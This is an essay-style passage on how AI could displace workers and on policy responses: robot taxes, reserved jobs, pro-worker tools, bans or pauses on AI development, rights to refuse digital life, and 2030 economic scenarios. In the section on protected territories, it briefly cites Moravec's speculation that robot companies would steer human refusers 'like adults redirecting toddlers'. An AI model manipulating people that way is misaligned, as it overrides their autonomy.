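An occupation can disappear without anyone losing a job if it shrinks no faster than its workers retire. In an invented example, an occupation has 1,000 workers, evenly spread in age from 25 to 65, so 25 retire every year. Machines take over the jobs at a steady pace. Employers stop hiring, and when retirements don't reduce the workforce fast enough, they dismiss the youngest workers. Retraining moves 20 people a year into comparable jobs elsewhere.

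| Years until the occupation disappears | Retire from it | Lose their jobs | Retrain | Left without comparable work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 500 | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| 10 | 250 | 750 | 200 | 550 |
| 5 | 125 | 875 | 100 | 775 |

Doubling the speed, from 20 years to 10, leaves more than five times as many people without comparable work.

Retraining also has limits that a slower pace would not remove. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI competes with some workers and complements others. The ratio between the two groups' wages depends only on how productive AI is, not on the size of each group. Normally, when workers leave a trade, those who remain are scarcer and can ask for higher pay. In this model, retraining helps the people who move but does not raise the relative pay of those who stay.

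Delaying the arrival of capable machines helps less than slowing the change if nobody uses the extra time. Suppose the machines arrive ten years late, but employers replace every retiree until then. An occupation with 1,000 workers will still have 1,000 when the machines arrive. For the delay to reduce that number, young people need to know the machines are coming early enough to choose other work.

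### Steering towards tools that need people

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, compare three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, a skilled trade with median pay of $79,000 in the United States. The first guides anyone who can use a screwdriver through a repair, so airlines no longer need to pay for training. The second suggests tests and repairs to trained mechanics, which lets them handle harder problems but may also let beginners compete with veterans. The third teaches mechanics to service spacecraft, which few people can do yet. They consider only this kind of technology, which creates new expert tasks, unambiguously good for workers. Even a faster wire stripper might lower an electrician's pay if the price of the work falls by more than output rises.

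Acemoglu and colleagues think AI is better suited to helping people than to replacing them. A tool that works alone has to be right almost every time, while one that advises a person only has to improve on what that person would have done without it. This advantage shrinks as AI becomes more reliable. They doubt that AGI is close, and their case for steering is much stronger if they are right about that.

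One reason firms may not buy such tools, however useful, is that a firm can gain from replacing a worker even when the economy loses. Suppose a worker earns $50 an hour because the firm depends on her knowledge, and could earn $30 elsewhere. A machine can do her job for $40 an hour. The firm saves $10 by replacing her, but she loses $20, so together they are $10 worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. They also blame AI companies' habit of selling automation and a research culture in which AGI is the highest goal.

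The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, objects that nobody can reliably predict which tools will help workers. He also objects to judging a tool bad for workers if it makes a skill less scarce. Mass schooling made reading and writing less scarce, but people don't consider it anti-worker.

Some of the evidence supports him. An AI assistant for cleaners in the Pacific Northwest explains tasks and checks the results, which Acemoglu and colleagues consider potentially good for workers. They guess that the technology is much like that of the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, and admit that they cannot forecast which use will prevail. On a Chinese delivery platform, a voice tool let couriers with impaired hearing talk to customers. These couriers caught up with others in reviews and surpassed them in performance, but some of their gain may have come from orders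 that other couriers would otherwise have delivered.

Gans wants economists to identify what the market gets wrong before they promote particular tools. The $50 worker is one answer, and the tax system is another. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes Acemoglu's proposal to tax labour and capital equally, so that firms do not save tax by replacing a person. Officials would not have to guess what a tool will do to apply this policy, but they would for the research subsidies Acemoglu also favours for AI that complements people. Those guesses may be easier to make in health care and education, which take about 18 and 6 per cent of US GDP and where governments pay for much of the work.

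Steering also becomes less useful if machines become good enough. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz find that steering helps most where the safety net works badly. As technology reduces the value of labour, the benefit of steering rises at first but declines past a threshold, and redistribution becomes the better policy. Their comparison is about welfare, but there is also a political case for steering. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whom dw2 quotes, warns of a "Turing Trap", in which people who lose their work to machines also lose the power to improve their position. Someone who shares that worry might spend a good deal to keep human work valuable, even if giving people cash would cost less.

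### Taxing or forbidding replacement

Economists usually advise governments to tax incomes rather than machines, because taxing machines makes production less efficient. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) find a temporary exception in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* In their model, robots replace workers in routine occupations and complement everyone else. Young people can choose their occupation, but older routine workers can no longer switch. Income taxes cannot target help to those older workers, but a robot tax raises their wages.

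If a robot can do a routine job for $30,000 a year, a person can earn little more than that for doing it. A 10 per cent tax on robots raises this limit to $33,000. The extra $3,000 a year is worth up to $30,000 to a 55-year-old with ten years left to work, which may justify some inefficiency from the tax. But it also encourages 20-year-olds to enter an occupation with no future. In the model, the best robot tax therefore falls to zero once the workers who could not switch occupations have retired.

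A temporary tax on robots need not be large. Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, used evidence on how robots affect wages at different income levels to estimate that the best US tax would be between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's value. They also show that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality is growing.

A tax of that size would barely slow a technology that is quickly getting cheaper. If the price of a machine halves every two years, as Hanson assumed for computers, a 3.7 per cent tax postpones the day the machine undercuts a worker by less than six weeks. A ten-year delay would require a tax of 3,100 per cent. The argument for a temporary tax also depends on young people having better occupations to enter, which they would not have under AGI.

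A law that reserves a job for people works no matter how cheap the machine becomes. Societies have banned profitable ways of producing things before, the usual example being child labour. But dw2 points out that factory owners had less and less to gain from employing children, because newer machines did not need small fingers and the economy needed educated adults. The gain from using robots, however, is growing. Under such a law, consumers would also pay more for worse medicine and teaching.

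Critics can also describe a reserved job as a hidden payment to the worker. Suppose a town bans driverless taxis, and each human driver costs passengers $40,000 a year more than a machine would. Passengers could give the driver the $40,000 instead, and the driver would have the day free. The best reply is that passengers might stop paying, and the driver could no longer strike in response because there would be no work to withhold. Yet a legislature can repeal the job protection as easily as the grant, and the protection doesn't help people who never got one of the reserved jobs. Reserving jobs makes most sense for older workers, for a limited time, or for jobs such as judging, where many people want a human for reasons other than cost.

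Reserving jobs for humans can also conflict with steering. Acemoglu and colleagues want looser occupational licensing so that more people can do expert work with AI's help, but reserved jobs usually need strict rules about who may do what.

A milder option is to pay firms to keep their workers. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, recommends rewarding firms that retain and redeploy staff if unemployment is around 5 per cent. If AI becomes a general substitute for labour, the paper suggests incentives for firms to spread job losses over time. But firms would also collect the money for people they meant to keep. At $5,000 a worker, a firm that kept all 100 of its employees when it would otherwise have dismissed ten would receive $500,000, or $50,000 for each job saved.

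### Slowing or banning AI development

The most drastic proposal before the US Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and introduced it three weeks later. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. (An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt the construction of data centres.)

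Sanders defends the ban mainly as a way to keep machines under human control, but it would also affect jobs. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include AI that merely matches human thinking across a broad range of tasks. This definition covers AGI that does mental work, so an effective ban would keep people in many office jobs indefinitely.

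The pause would do less for workers. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would apply to systems that took at least 10^25 operations to train. Companies could not train or modify these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Firms are still finding uses for models already on the market, and under the pause alone they could keep replacing workers with them for years.

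Another part of the bill might also ban today's models. It prohibits any system with a "precursor" trait that could lead to superintelligence, such as the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors say current models can do this, so the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies have already built. People who break the law recklessly could go to prison for up to 20 years. Even the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a permanent ban by one country, though he could accept a pause of several years.

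By early December 2026 the bill had not become law. The House and Senate versions had gone to committees, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January. Casar also wants a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) and thinks some Republicans might support it.

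AI companies have proposed much smaller delays. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He rejects a full pause. His reasons, quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, include the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first.

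The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, modelled the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay would have so little effect because Anthropic's other research would continue during it.

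Amodei's proposal for waiting periods would do more. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. This targets the part of the process that is speeding up. In November the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland's median estimate is that applying the wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would add a delay of about four weeks if it continued throughout. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gets similar results for superintelligence, but it uses the same model as Lifland, so it doesn't independently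 confirm the estimate.

These delays are short for workers: in the occupation of 1,000 people, about ten would retire in five months. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its plan to hold off superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, 250 of the 1,000 workers could retire during the delay and another 200 could retrain, provided employers stopped hiring now.

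During such a long delay, some patients would die waiting for treatments that faster AI research would have found. The agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose would preserve today's safe uses of AI, but discoveries that need better systems would have to wait. This objection is strongest against slowing AI just to save jobs, because a richer economy could compensate people for lost wages later. It is weaker if the delay protects something that money could not restore, such as voters' control over a government with an automated army.

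### Rivals

A firm that keeps its workers may lose customers to one that replaces them with machines, which is a reason to apply the same rules to every firm. Whether a country can protect jobs by acting alone depends on the kind of work. Cars from an automated foreign factory can undercut cars that people build at home, unless the government taxes imports. But a foreign robot cannot drive a taxi or care for a patient in Ohio without permission, so a country can protect local services alone, though prices will be higher.

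AI development is harder for one country to slow alone. Vinge thought a ban would only hand the technology to someone else, and many people now expect China to overtake the United States if American companies slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is less likely than people think, because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones. They copy proven methods and train on American models' answers. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American companies. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less progress to copy. Limits on American companies' computing power or research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

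In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause, partly so that "societal structures" could keep up. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) remarks that a pause would be convenient for Anthropic, which would go on earning billions while its competitors stood still. This possible conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone other than the leading company set the terms, but it does not make a pause a bad idea.

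Even on ChinaTalk's figures, the United States could gain only months by acting alone, while retirement and retraining take years. Lifland also thinks more time is needed, because he doubts that anyone will learn to align superintelligence within a year or two. He wants the United States to pause AI research at once, as a signal to China, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues propose that the two countries lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, with inspections because neither trusts the other.

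## The view that people must be free to refuse digital life

Slowing AI would give people longer to adapt to it, but some people do not want to adapt. They may object to surveillance or to machines making decisions about them, or just prefer paper and face-to-face conversation. The lawyers who defend their freedom to refuse mostly write about the internet and smartphones. Futurists have asked what would happen to people who turned down brain implants or mind uploading. Both groups want people to have some freedom to refuse, but they disagree about how much everyone else would owe those who do.

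### How a convenience becomes a requirement

A technology can become compulsory without anyone ordering people to use it. Suppose a bank launches an app, and most customers switch because it saves them a trip. Each branch then serves fewer people at a higher cost per visit, so the bank closes branches. Customers who preferred the counter lose it, even though everyone who switched did so freely.

In 2012 the human-rights researcher Dariusz Kloza and a colleague saw more benefits than drawbacks in a right to internet access. Writing on Völkerrechtsblog in 2021, Kloza was more worried about people who could not avoid the internet. Banking and applications for social assistance had moved mostly, and sometimes wholly, online. He thinks this is equally unfair to people who could go online but would rather not and to people who lack the money or skills.

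Work could go the same way with AI. Three contributors to Imagining the Digital Future's *Work Quake*, a collection of expert essays, describe pressure to accept AI, though none expects a law against refusing it. John Laudun writes that most people he hears from who take up AI do so because they are desperate to keep a foothold in the job market. James Hutson estimates that about 30 per cent of people see AI as an existential threat and refuse to retrain for it, and he expects many of them to quickly lose their place in the economy. Stephen Downes thinks resistance to AI will come to seem "inconvenient, unhelpful and unwelcome", much as objections to cash machines did.

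### The case for a right to refuse

Laukyte (2023), in *Understanding Freedom in the Age of Machines*, starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's idea of negative liberty, the area within which a person can act without interference from others. She concludes that this area exists but is very small for someone who wants to be free of digital technology.

Kużelewska, Malinowski and Tomaszuk (2025), in *Human Rights and Digital Choice*, give four reasons to protect the freedom to refuse digital life. Staying offline is the surest way to control one's personal data. How much technology to live with is a personal decision, like other decisions about how to live. Freedom of expression includes the freedom to keep quiet or to choose another medium. Online-only services shut out many people who are old, disabled or poor. Custers (2022), in *New digital rights*, adds that privacy is not the only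 concern, because someone whose messages are secure can still find it exhausting to be always online.

Kloza compares two European cases with opposite outcomes. In 1993 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in a case about compulsory union membership that freedom of association includes the freedom not to join. In the 1980s a European commission found that a compulsory school uniform did not violate rights. For a person who objects to handing over personal data, having to go online is more like having to join the union. For a person who just finds websites annoying, it is more like having to wear the uniform. Kużelewska and colleagues accept that human-rights law protects people only from serious impositions, so a person who is just annoyed would probably lose in court.

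They think existing European rights already protect people who stay offline, and that a separate right is unrealistic for now, partly because human rights are universal while only 39 per cent of people in Africa have internet access. This reason seems weak, since a right not to need the internet would be most valuable to people who don't have it. Kużelewska and Kloza (2025), in their *Series editors’ preface* to a book on the subject, call non-use "a human right in the making" and suggest that it could grow into a right not to use a technology. Custers proposes a right to be offline only for debate, and doubts that a life entirely without the internet is realistic.

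AI is harder to refuse than a phone. Downes expects most of it to work unnoticed, in cars and power grids. Nobody could live in a modern city and avoid everything AI helps to run. A workable right to refuse AI would therefore have to be narrower, such as a right to deal with a person or to have a person make the decision. Even that could give people little protection because, as Laukyte points out, an official may approve whatever the machine recommends.

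### What futurists offer people who stay as they are

In *Morphological Freedom*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg (2013) defends refusal as part of a wider freedom. He argues that people cannot pursue happiness unless they are free to act, and cannot be free unless they control their own bodies, including the freedom to change them. On this view, nobody may stop a person from getting an implant or force one on them. But this is a negative right, so it does not oblige anyone to pay for the implant or to help those who refuse it.

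Sandberg has a practical reason for defending the freedom to change one's body together with the freedom to refuse. Rules that rest only on fear of a technology lose support as people get used to it. If the same rule also protects people who want to change their bodies, those people have a reason to keep defending it. The alliance might not last, though, because they would need the rule less once nobody tried to stop them.

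In a 1999 book, the futurist Ray Kurzweil imagined how people who refuse augmentation would live in 2099. He called people who still think mainly with their own neurons MOSHs, for "Mostly Original Substrate Humans". A "grandfather" law protects them, and the augmented treat them with respect and even compose music simple enough for them to follow. But people without implants cannot converse meaningfully with people who have them, and do none of the serious work. When a campaigner for unaugmented life gives a good talk, one of Kurzweil's characters assumes she must secretly have an implant.

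In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec instead proposed that people who wanted to augment themselves beyond broad human limits should have to leave Earth. Those who stayed could still improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within those limits. Anyone who left would give up their legal standing as a human, along with their vote, income and police protection, in return for complete freedom and enough money to set up a comfortable home in space. Moravec worried that people with unlimited powers, who would not be bound by the laws built into robots, might "trample the planet".

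Moravec's plan conflicts with Sandberg's principle that nobody has a moral right to prevent people from changing themselves. Moravec doesn't forbid the change, but exile is a harsh condition to place on it. His plan makes more sense if augmented people would be dangerous to live beside, and much less if they would only be cleverer than their neighbours.

The physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* describes several possible futures, including a compromise in which property rights divide the Earth into machine zones, mixed zones and human-only zones. The human-only zones exclude augmented people and any machine as intelligent as a human, but augmented people can live elsewhere.

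Amodei worries more that people who refuse will harm themselves. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he fears that the people least able to make good decisions might turn down the technology that would help them decide better, then fall further behind and could end up as an underclass. He thinks it would be wrong to coerce them, and suggests improving their understanding of science instead. He also notes that most people who complain about new technology end up adopting it. This is reassuring to someone who thinks refusal is a mistake, but Kloza might reply that people adopt many technologies because they have lost the alternative.

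### Nozick's communities

The theory behind separate zones comes from the third part of the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick doubted that any single society could be best for everybody, and asked readers to try to design one that would suit Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra. He proposed a framework in which people could form whatever communities they liked. A community could make strict rules for its members, provided they had joined voluntarily and could leave. A central authority would stop communities from attacking one another and would enforce the right to leave.

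Under this framework, one town could ban AI and the next could require every resident to use it. People who refuse the technology would need only enough like-minded people to start a town, rather than having to win a national argument about it.

Nozick supported the idea with a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like, but everyone in it can leave to create their own. Your world will last only if its people cannot do better elsewhere. They won't let you take more than you contribute, because they could leave and start again without you. But if you contribute a lot, people in other worlds will offer you good terms to join them. Competition for members therefore protects people who have something to contribute.

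That protection would fail many people under full automation, since a community run by machines would gain little by attracting another human. Refusers might do better living together in a town without capable machines, where people would still need nurses, farmers and builders. Work there would still pay and would give them some leverage over one another. Restrepo's imaginary zone without AGI works the same way, as long as its people have enough land and energy.

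Nozick knew that real communities would be more complicated than those in his model. They affect their neighbours, and moving between them costs money. Some might also keep their members ignorant of the alternatives, a danger that is greatest for children who grow up in them.

### Four levels of protection

Someone who says that people "must be free to refuse" could mean any of four things, which ask very different amounts of everyone else.

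| Protection | What refusers get | What everyone else has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-punishment | No fines, forced treatment or loss of rights | Leave them alone |
| A guaranteed offline route | Essential services on paper, by phone or in person | Keep those services running |
| A guaranteed livelihood | Enough to live on without using the technology | Provide money or land |
| A protected territory | A place whose rules keep the technology out | Give up some land and respect the border |

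Sandberg's principle supports not punishing people who refuse digital life, and Kloza and Kużelewska also want an offline route. Moravec's plan includes a livelihood and a territory, while Tegmark's zones mainly provide territory.

### Non-punishment

Sandberg imagines a health official who can restore lost functions to disabled people and sees that curing everyone would save money. Some patients would be delighted, but others have built their lives and identities around their disability and don't want to change. Banning forced treatment would not fully protect them, because the official could still denounce them as irresponsible for wasting public money. Sandberg therefore also wants a law against discrimination and a culture of tolerance.

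The official is right that a person's refusal can be expensive or dangerous for others. Kużelewska and colleagues would not let people refuse a technology in ways that harm others. One way to apply this limit is to charge refusers for the harm they cause and no more. If human drivers each caused $1,000 more damage to other people a year than driverless cars did, a yearly charge of $1,000 would cover the damage, but $5,000 would punish them for refusing. The same rule would stop refusers from free-riding on insurance that other people's caution keeps cheap.

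A rule against punishing refusers would require little of powerful neighbours, but it would also do little to help refusers. It would not help a translator who refused to use AI and could no longer find clients, because nobody would have punished her. Terri Horton, another contributor to Imagining the Digital Future, suggests that such workers might look for "analog-only" jobs, but these jobs may be scarce.

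### A guaranteed offline route

Charging people who refuse digital services the full cost of serving them works badly when fixed costs are high. Suppose a country of 10 million people spends $10 million a year on offices that accept paper forms. If a million people use the offices, the cost is $10 per user. If only 10,000 do, it is $1,000 per user, and a fee that high would force most of them online. If the whole population shares the bill, the cost is $1 per person.

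Custers reports that banks in many countries already charge extra to customers who don't bank online. Kużelewska and colleagues want banks, health services and utilities to offer an offline route without extra fees or delays. They mention the objection that such a right could paralyse modern systems, and answer that the right would depend on the context and that people could waive it. They would also reserve it for individuals, so that a company could not go "offline" to escape scrutiny.

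Many of the people who visit public offices in person have no choice, since more than 40 per cent of Europeans lack basic digital skills. Taxpayers who use the website might still object to subsidising people who simply prefer paper, but the offices would be useful to everyone during a cyberattack or a power cut, provided the staff could work without their computers.

That condition may be difficult to meet. If a clerk types every paper form into an AI system, the visitor avoids the screen but still depends on the system. An offline route spares people from having to own devices and manage accounts, but it protects them from the system's errors only if a human has the time, knowledge and authority to overrule it.

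### A guaranteed livelihood

Refusing is easier for someone with a pension than for someone who needs a job. Moravec's pensions would go to everyone who remained human, whether or not they used robots. Critics could call this free-riding, because refusers would reject the machines and still live on what the machines produce.

The objection that people who refuse digital life are free riders is fair while others have to work to support them. Under full automation, though, someone who spends all day with an AI assistant produces no more than a neighbour who reads paper books. Both live on the output of machines, so it would be odd to call only one of them a free rider. Paying everyone the same amount would neither reward nor penalise refusal.

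Growth would also make the payments more affordable. If 1 per cent of the population refused and each received today's average income, they would take 1 per cent of today's output. If output grew 32-fold and the population stayed the same, the same payments would take about 0.03 per cent. However, a payment would buy less for a refuser who insisted on human doctors and teachers, who would cost far more than the machines other people used. A government could reasonably guarantee refusers basic care from a person without paying for a human every time they preferred one.

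A payment also leaves refusers dependent on the payer, who could later require them to register through an app or wear a health monitor. Owning a farm would make them more independent, but only if they could keep it.

### A protected territory

Rising land prices could break up a community of refusers even if nobody attacked it. If land prices kept pace with a 32-fold rise in output, a $500,000 farm would be worth $16 million. Some families would sell, and each sale would leave the others with fewer neighbours and customers. The community could prevent this by owning the land jointly, but then members who left might get nothing, which would make Nozick's right to leave much less useful. Moravec's departing humans get a payment to start again, and people leaving a community of refusers would need one too.

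Reserving the land would also burden outsiders, who could not use it for homes, solar farms or data centres. One reply draws on Nozick's theory of property, which holds that people may take unowned resources only if this leaves others no worse off than before. If machine-run companies took so much land and energy that refusers could no longer live as they used to, the refusers would have a claim to compensation, which could take the form of a territory. This argument supports reserving a modest share of the land better than it supports Moravec's proposal to reserve the whole Earth. Refusers would also need to pay for benefits they accepted from outside, such as hospital treatment, and follow rules against spreading disease.

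For people who refuse digital life, lack of power is a harder problem than lack of money. A town that bans advanced machines cannot defend itself against neighbours that have them. Nozick relied on a central authority to keep the peace, but in a world of superintelligent machines, only other such machines could do this. Moravec accepted this, and expected people who refused to live under the protection of robot companies with laws built into their software. Those companies would study their customers closely enough to steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers". According to The Futurist (1999), he also thought people might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or like pets.

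Small countries already live safely beside much stronger ones. Costa Rica has had no army since the late 1940s, but it has allies and trading partners who would lose something if a neighbour invaded. A community of people who refuse digital life might have neither. Its members would be safer if they could still vote in the surrounding country and sue it, although those rights would depend on institutions that machines might largely run.

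## How far and how fast wages and jobs could fall

Many of the disputes between these views are about how much work machines will take over, how soon, and what will happen to pay. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out these numbers for the United States up to 2030 under a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario, without attaching a probability to any of them. Anthropic's research institute published the paper in September. The Jones cited here is the growth economist Charles Jones, not Benjamin Jones.

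### A model of the years to 2030

The model breaks work into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task into instances, such as reviewing one contract. Either a worker or a machine does each instance, whichever costs less. AI can help the worker or do the instance alone. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, which makes them complements. If AI makes contract reviews 10 per cent cheaper, clients buy only about 5 per cent more of them, so law firms need fewer hours of work even if AI only assists their lawyers.

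Workers belong to one of two groups. Managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers have "cognitive" jobs, which make up 62 per cent of employment. Everyone else, from cooks to electricians, does work that AI cannot affect. As AI takes over cognitive tasks, some cognitive workers have to find jobs in the other group, which is slow and difficult. When unemployed sales and office workers find work, 28 per cent move to the other group, but only 10 per cent of managers and professionals do.

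AI's effect on productivity is roughly the product of four numbers: labour's share of income, the share of tasks AI can affect, the share of instances of those tasks in which people use it, and the productivity gain in each of those instances. In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 per cent by 2030. (The last number is a logarithm, equivalent to a gain of 57 per cent.) GDP rises by more than 3 per cent because higher returns attract investment.

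The first three rows of the table are assumptions, and the rest are results. The wage and GDP figures are relative to an economy without AI.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of this that AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
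| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +34% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario is close to the best-known sceptical estimate. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimated that AI could affect about 20 per cent of work and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of that within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all work. With average cost savings of about 14 per cent on that work, productivity would rise by about 0.7 per cent over the decade. The modest scenario has nearly the same share of work and the same productivity gain, but reaches them by 2030. Acemoglu's 20 per cent now looks low because it came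 from ratings of what 2023 models could do. His guess about how much of this work firms would automate is harder to dismiss.

### Lower pay or fewer jobs

In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because their share of income falls from about 60 to 45 per cent while output is 32 per cent higher. Cognitive workers' total pay is 31 per cent lower than it would have been without AI, but other workers gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose. The owners of capital receive the whole increase in GDP, which raises their income by 81 per cent.

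Whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues assume that each year wages close half the gap to the level at which every cognitive worker would have a job. If wages adjusted at once, they would end up 42 per cent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 per cent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If closing half the gap took seven years, wages would end up 3 per cent higher than without AI, but 24 per cent of cognitive workers would be unemployed, so steady wages would not show that jobs were safe.

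The average wage also depends on how readily investors supply capital. The model assumes that the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the rental price of capital. With this assumption, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 10 per cent above the no-AI path. If the capital stock grew by only 1 per cent for each such rise, the average wage would end up 9 per cent below that path.

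Even without dramatic progress, workers could do badly if AI takes over a lot of work without doing it much more cheaply. Korinek and colleagues model a case with the substantial scenario's AI, scarce capital, and the extreme scenario's rates of automation and re-employment. GDP ends up 7 per cent higher, but total pay falls by about 4 per cent of GDP. Making up cognitive workers' losses would take 84 per cent of the economy's gain, compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario. This case is much like the mediocre AI that Benjamin Jones called the nightmare scenario.

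### What the model leaves out

The scenarios' most important omission is robotics. Electricians and cooks earn a third more in the extreme scenario because machines cannot do their work and displaced office workers are slow to learn it. Capable robots would remove the first reason and leave office workers with fewer jobs to move into. Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios at 2030 largely because of this.

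The model also understates the cost of changing jobs. In the model, an accountant who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage from the first day. In reality, displaced workers who find new jobs typically lose 10 to 20 per cent of their pay, and those who change occupation lose the most. It also omits financial crises, political upheaval, and the further job losses that occur when lost wages reduce spending.

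Some of the omissions make the model's growth estimates too low. In the model, AI speeds up research only by enlarging the economy, and with it the research budget. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is just 0.6 per cent larger by 2030. Better technology in the model does not automate more tasks, so an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described cannot happen unless its effects are built into the assumptions.

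### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked about eight tasks, ranging from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, and the median respondent expects AI to match skilled professionals on six of them by 2030. The median respondent also expects people to use AI for 40 per cent of what it can do, with about half of that use needing no worker. Respondents at the median expect AI to cut the time a suitable task takes by about a third, and expect a worker who loses a job to AI to need eight months to find a new occupation.

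With these answers as inputs, the model gives results close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 per cent higher and unemployment at 4.6 per cent. The respondents did not predict those figures themselves, and only 3,259 of them answered all the questions used in the calculation. They also disagreed widely about how much time AI will save on a task that suits it. About 30 per cent expect it to save none, while 49 per cent expect it to cut the time at least in half.

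### The American economy in late 2026

The latest figures show no sign of mass unemployment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026), US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment dipped to 4 per cent because 178,000 people left the workforce. IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026) puts the rate a year earlier at 4.5 per cent. Employers have added an average of 70,000 jobs a month this year, far fewer than in 2023 and 2024. But because baby boomers are retiring and immigration is down, the country may need almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

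Hourly pay rose by 3 per cent over the year, less than prices did. Common Dreams' *Just in Time for Holidays, Grim Jobs Report Offers Latest Evidence* quotes Anna Wong of Bloomberg Economics, who speculated that AI was holding pay down, based on a divergence between raises in goods and service industries. About 28 per cent of the unemployed have been looking for work for at least 27 weeks. This is the highest share outside a recession since 1950, according to the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, as reported in Infokava's *US jobs market unexpectedly stalls* (2026). Difficulty changing occupation would lengthen job searches, but so would a general reluctance to hire.

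Companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while employers nationwide normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. The count may be too high, since AI is a more flattering explanation than weak sales, or too low, since it excludes people whom firms decided not to hire. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, but those jobs could disappear if the building boom ends.

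AI's effect on productivity is not obvious either. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026). But the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour was only 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Building data centres raises GDP whether or not the AI they run makes anyone more productive.

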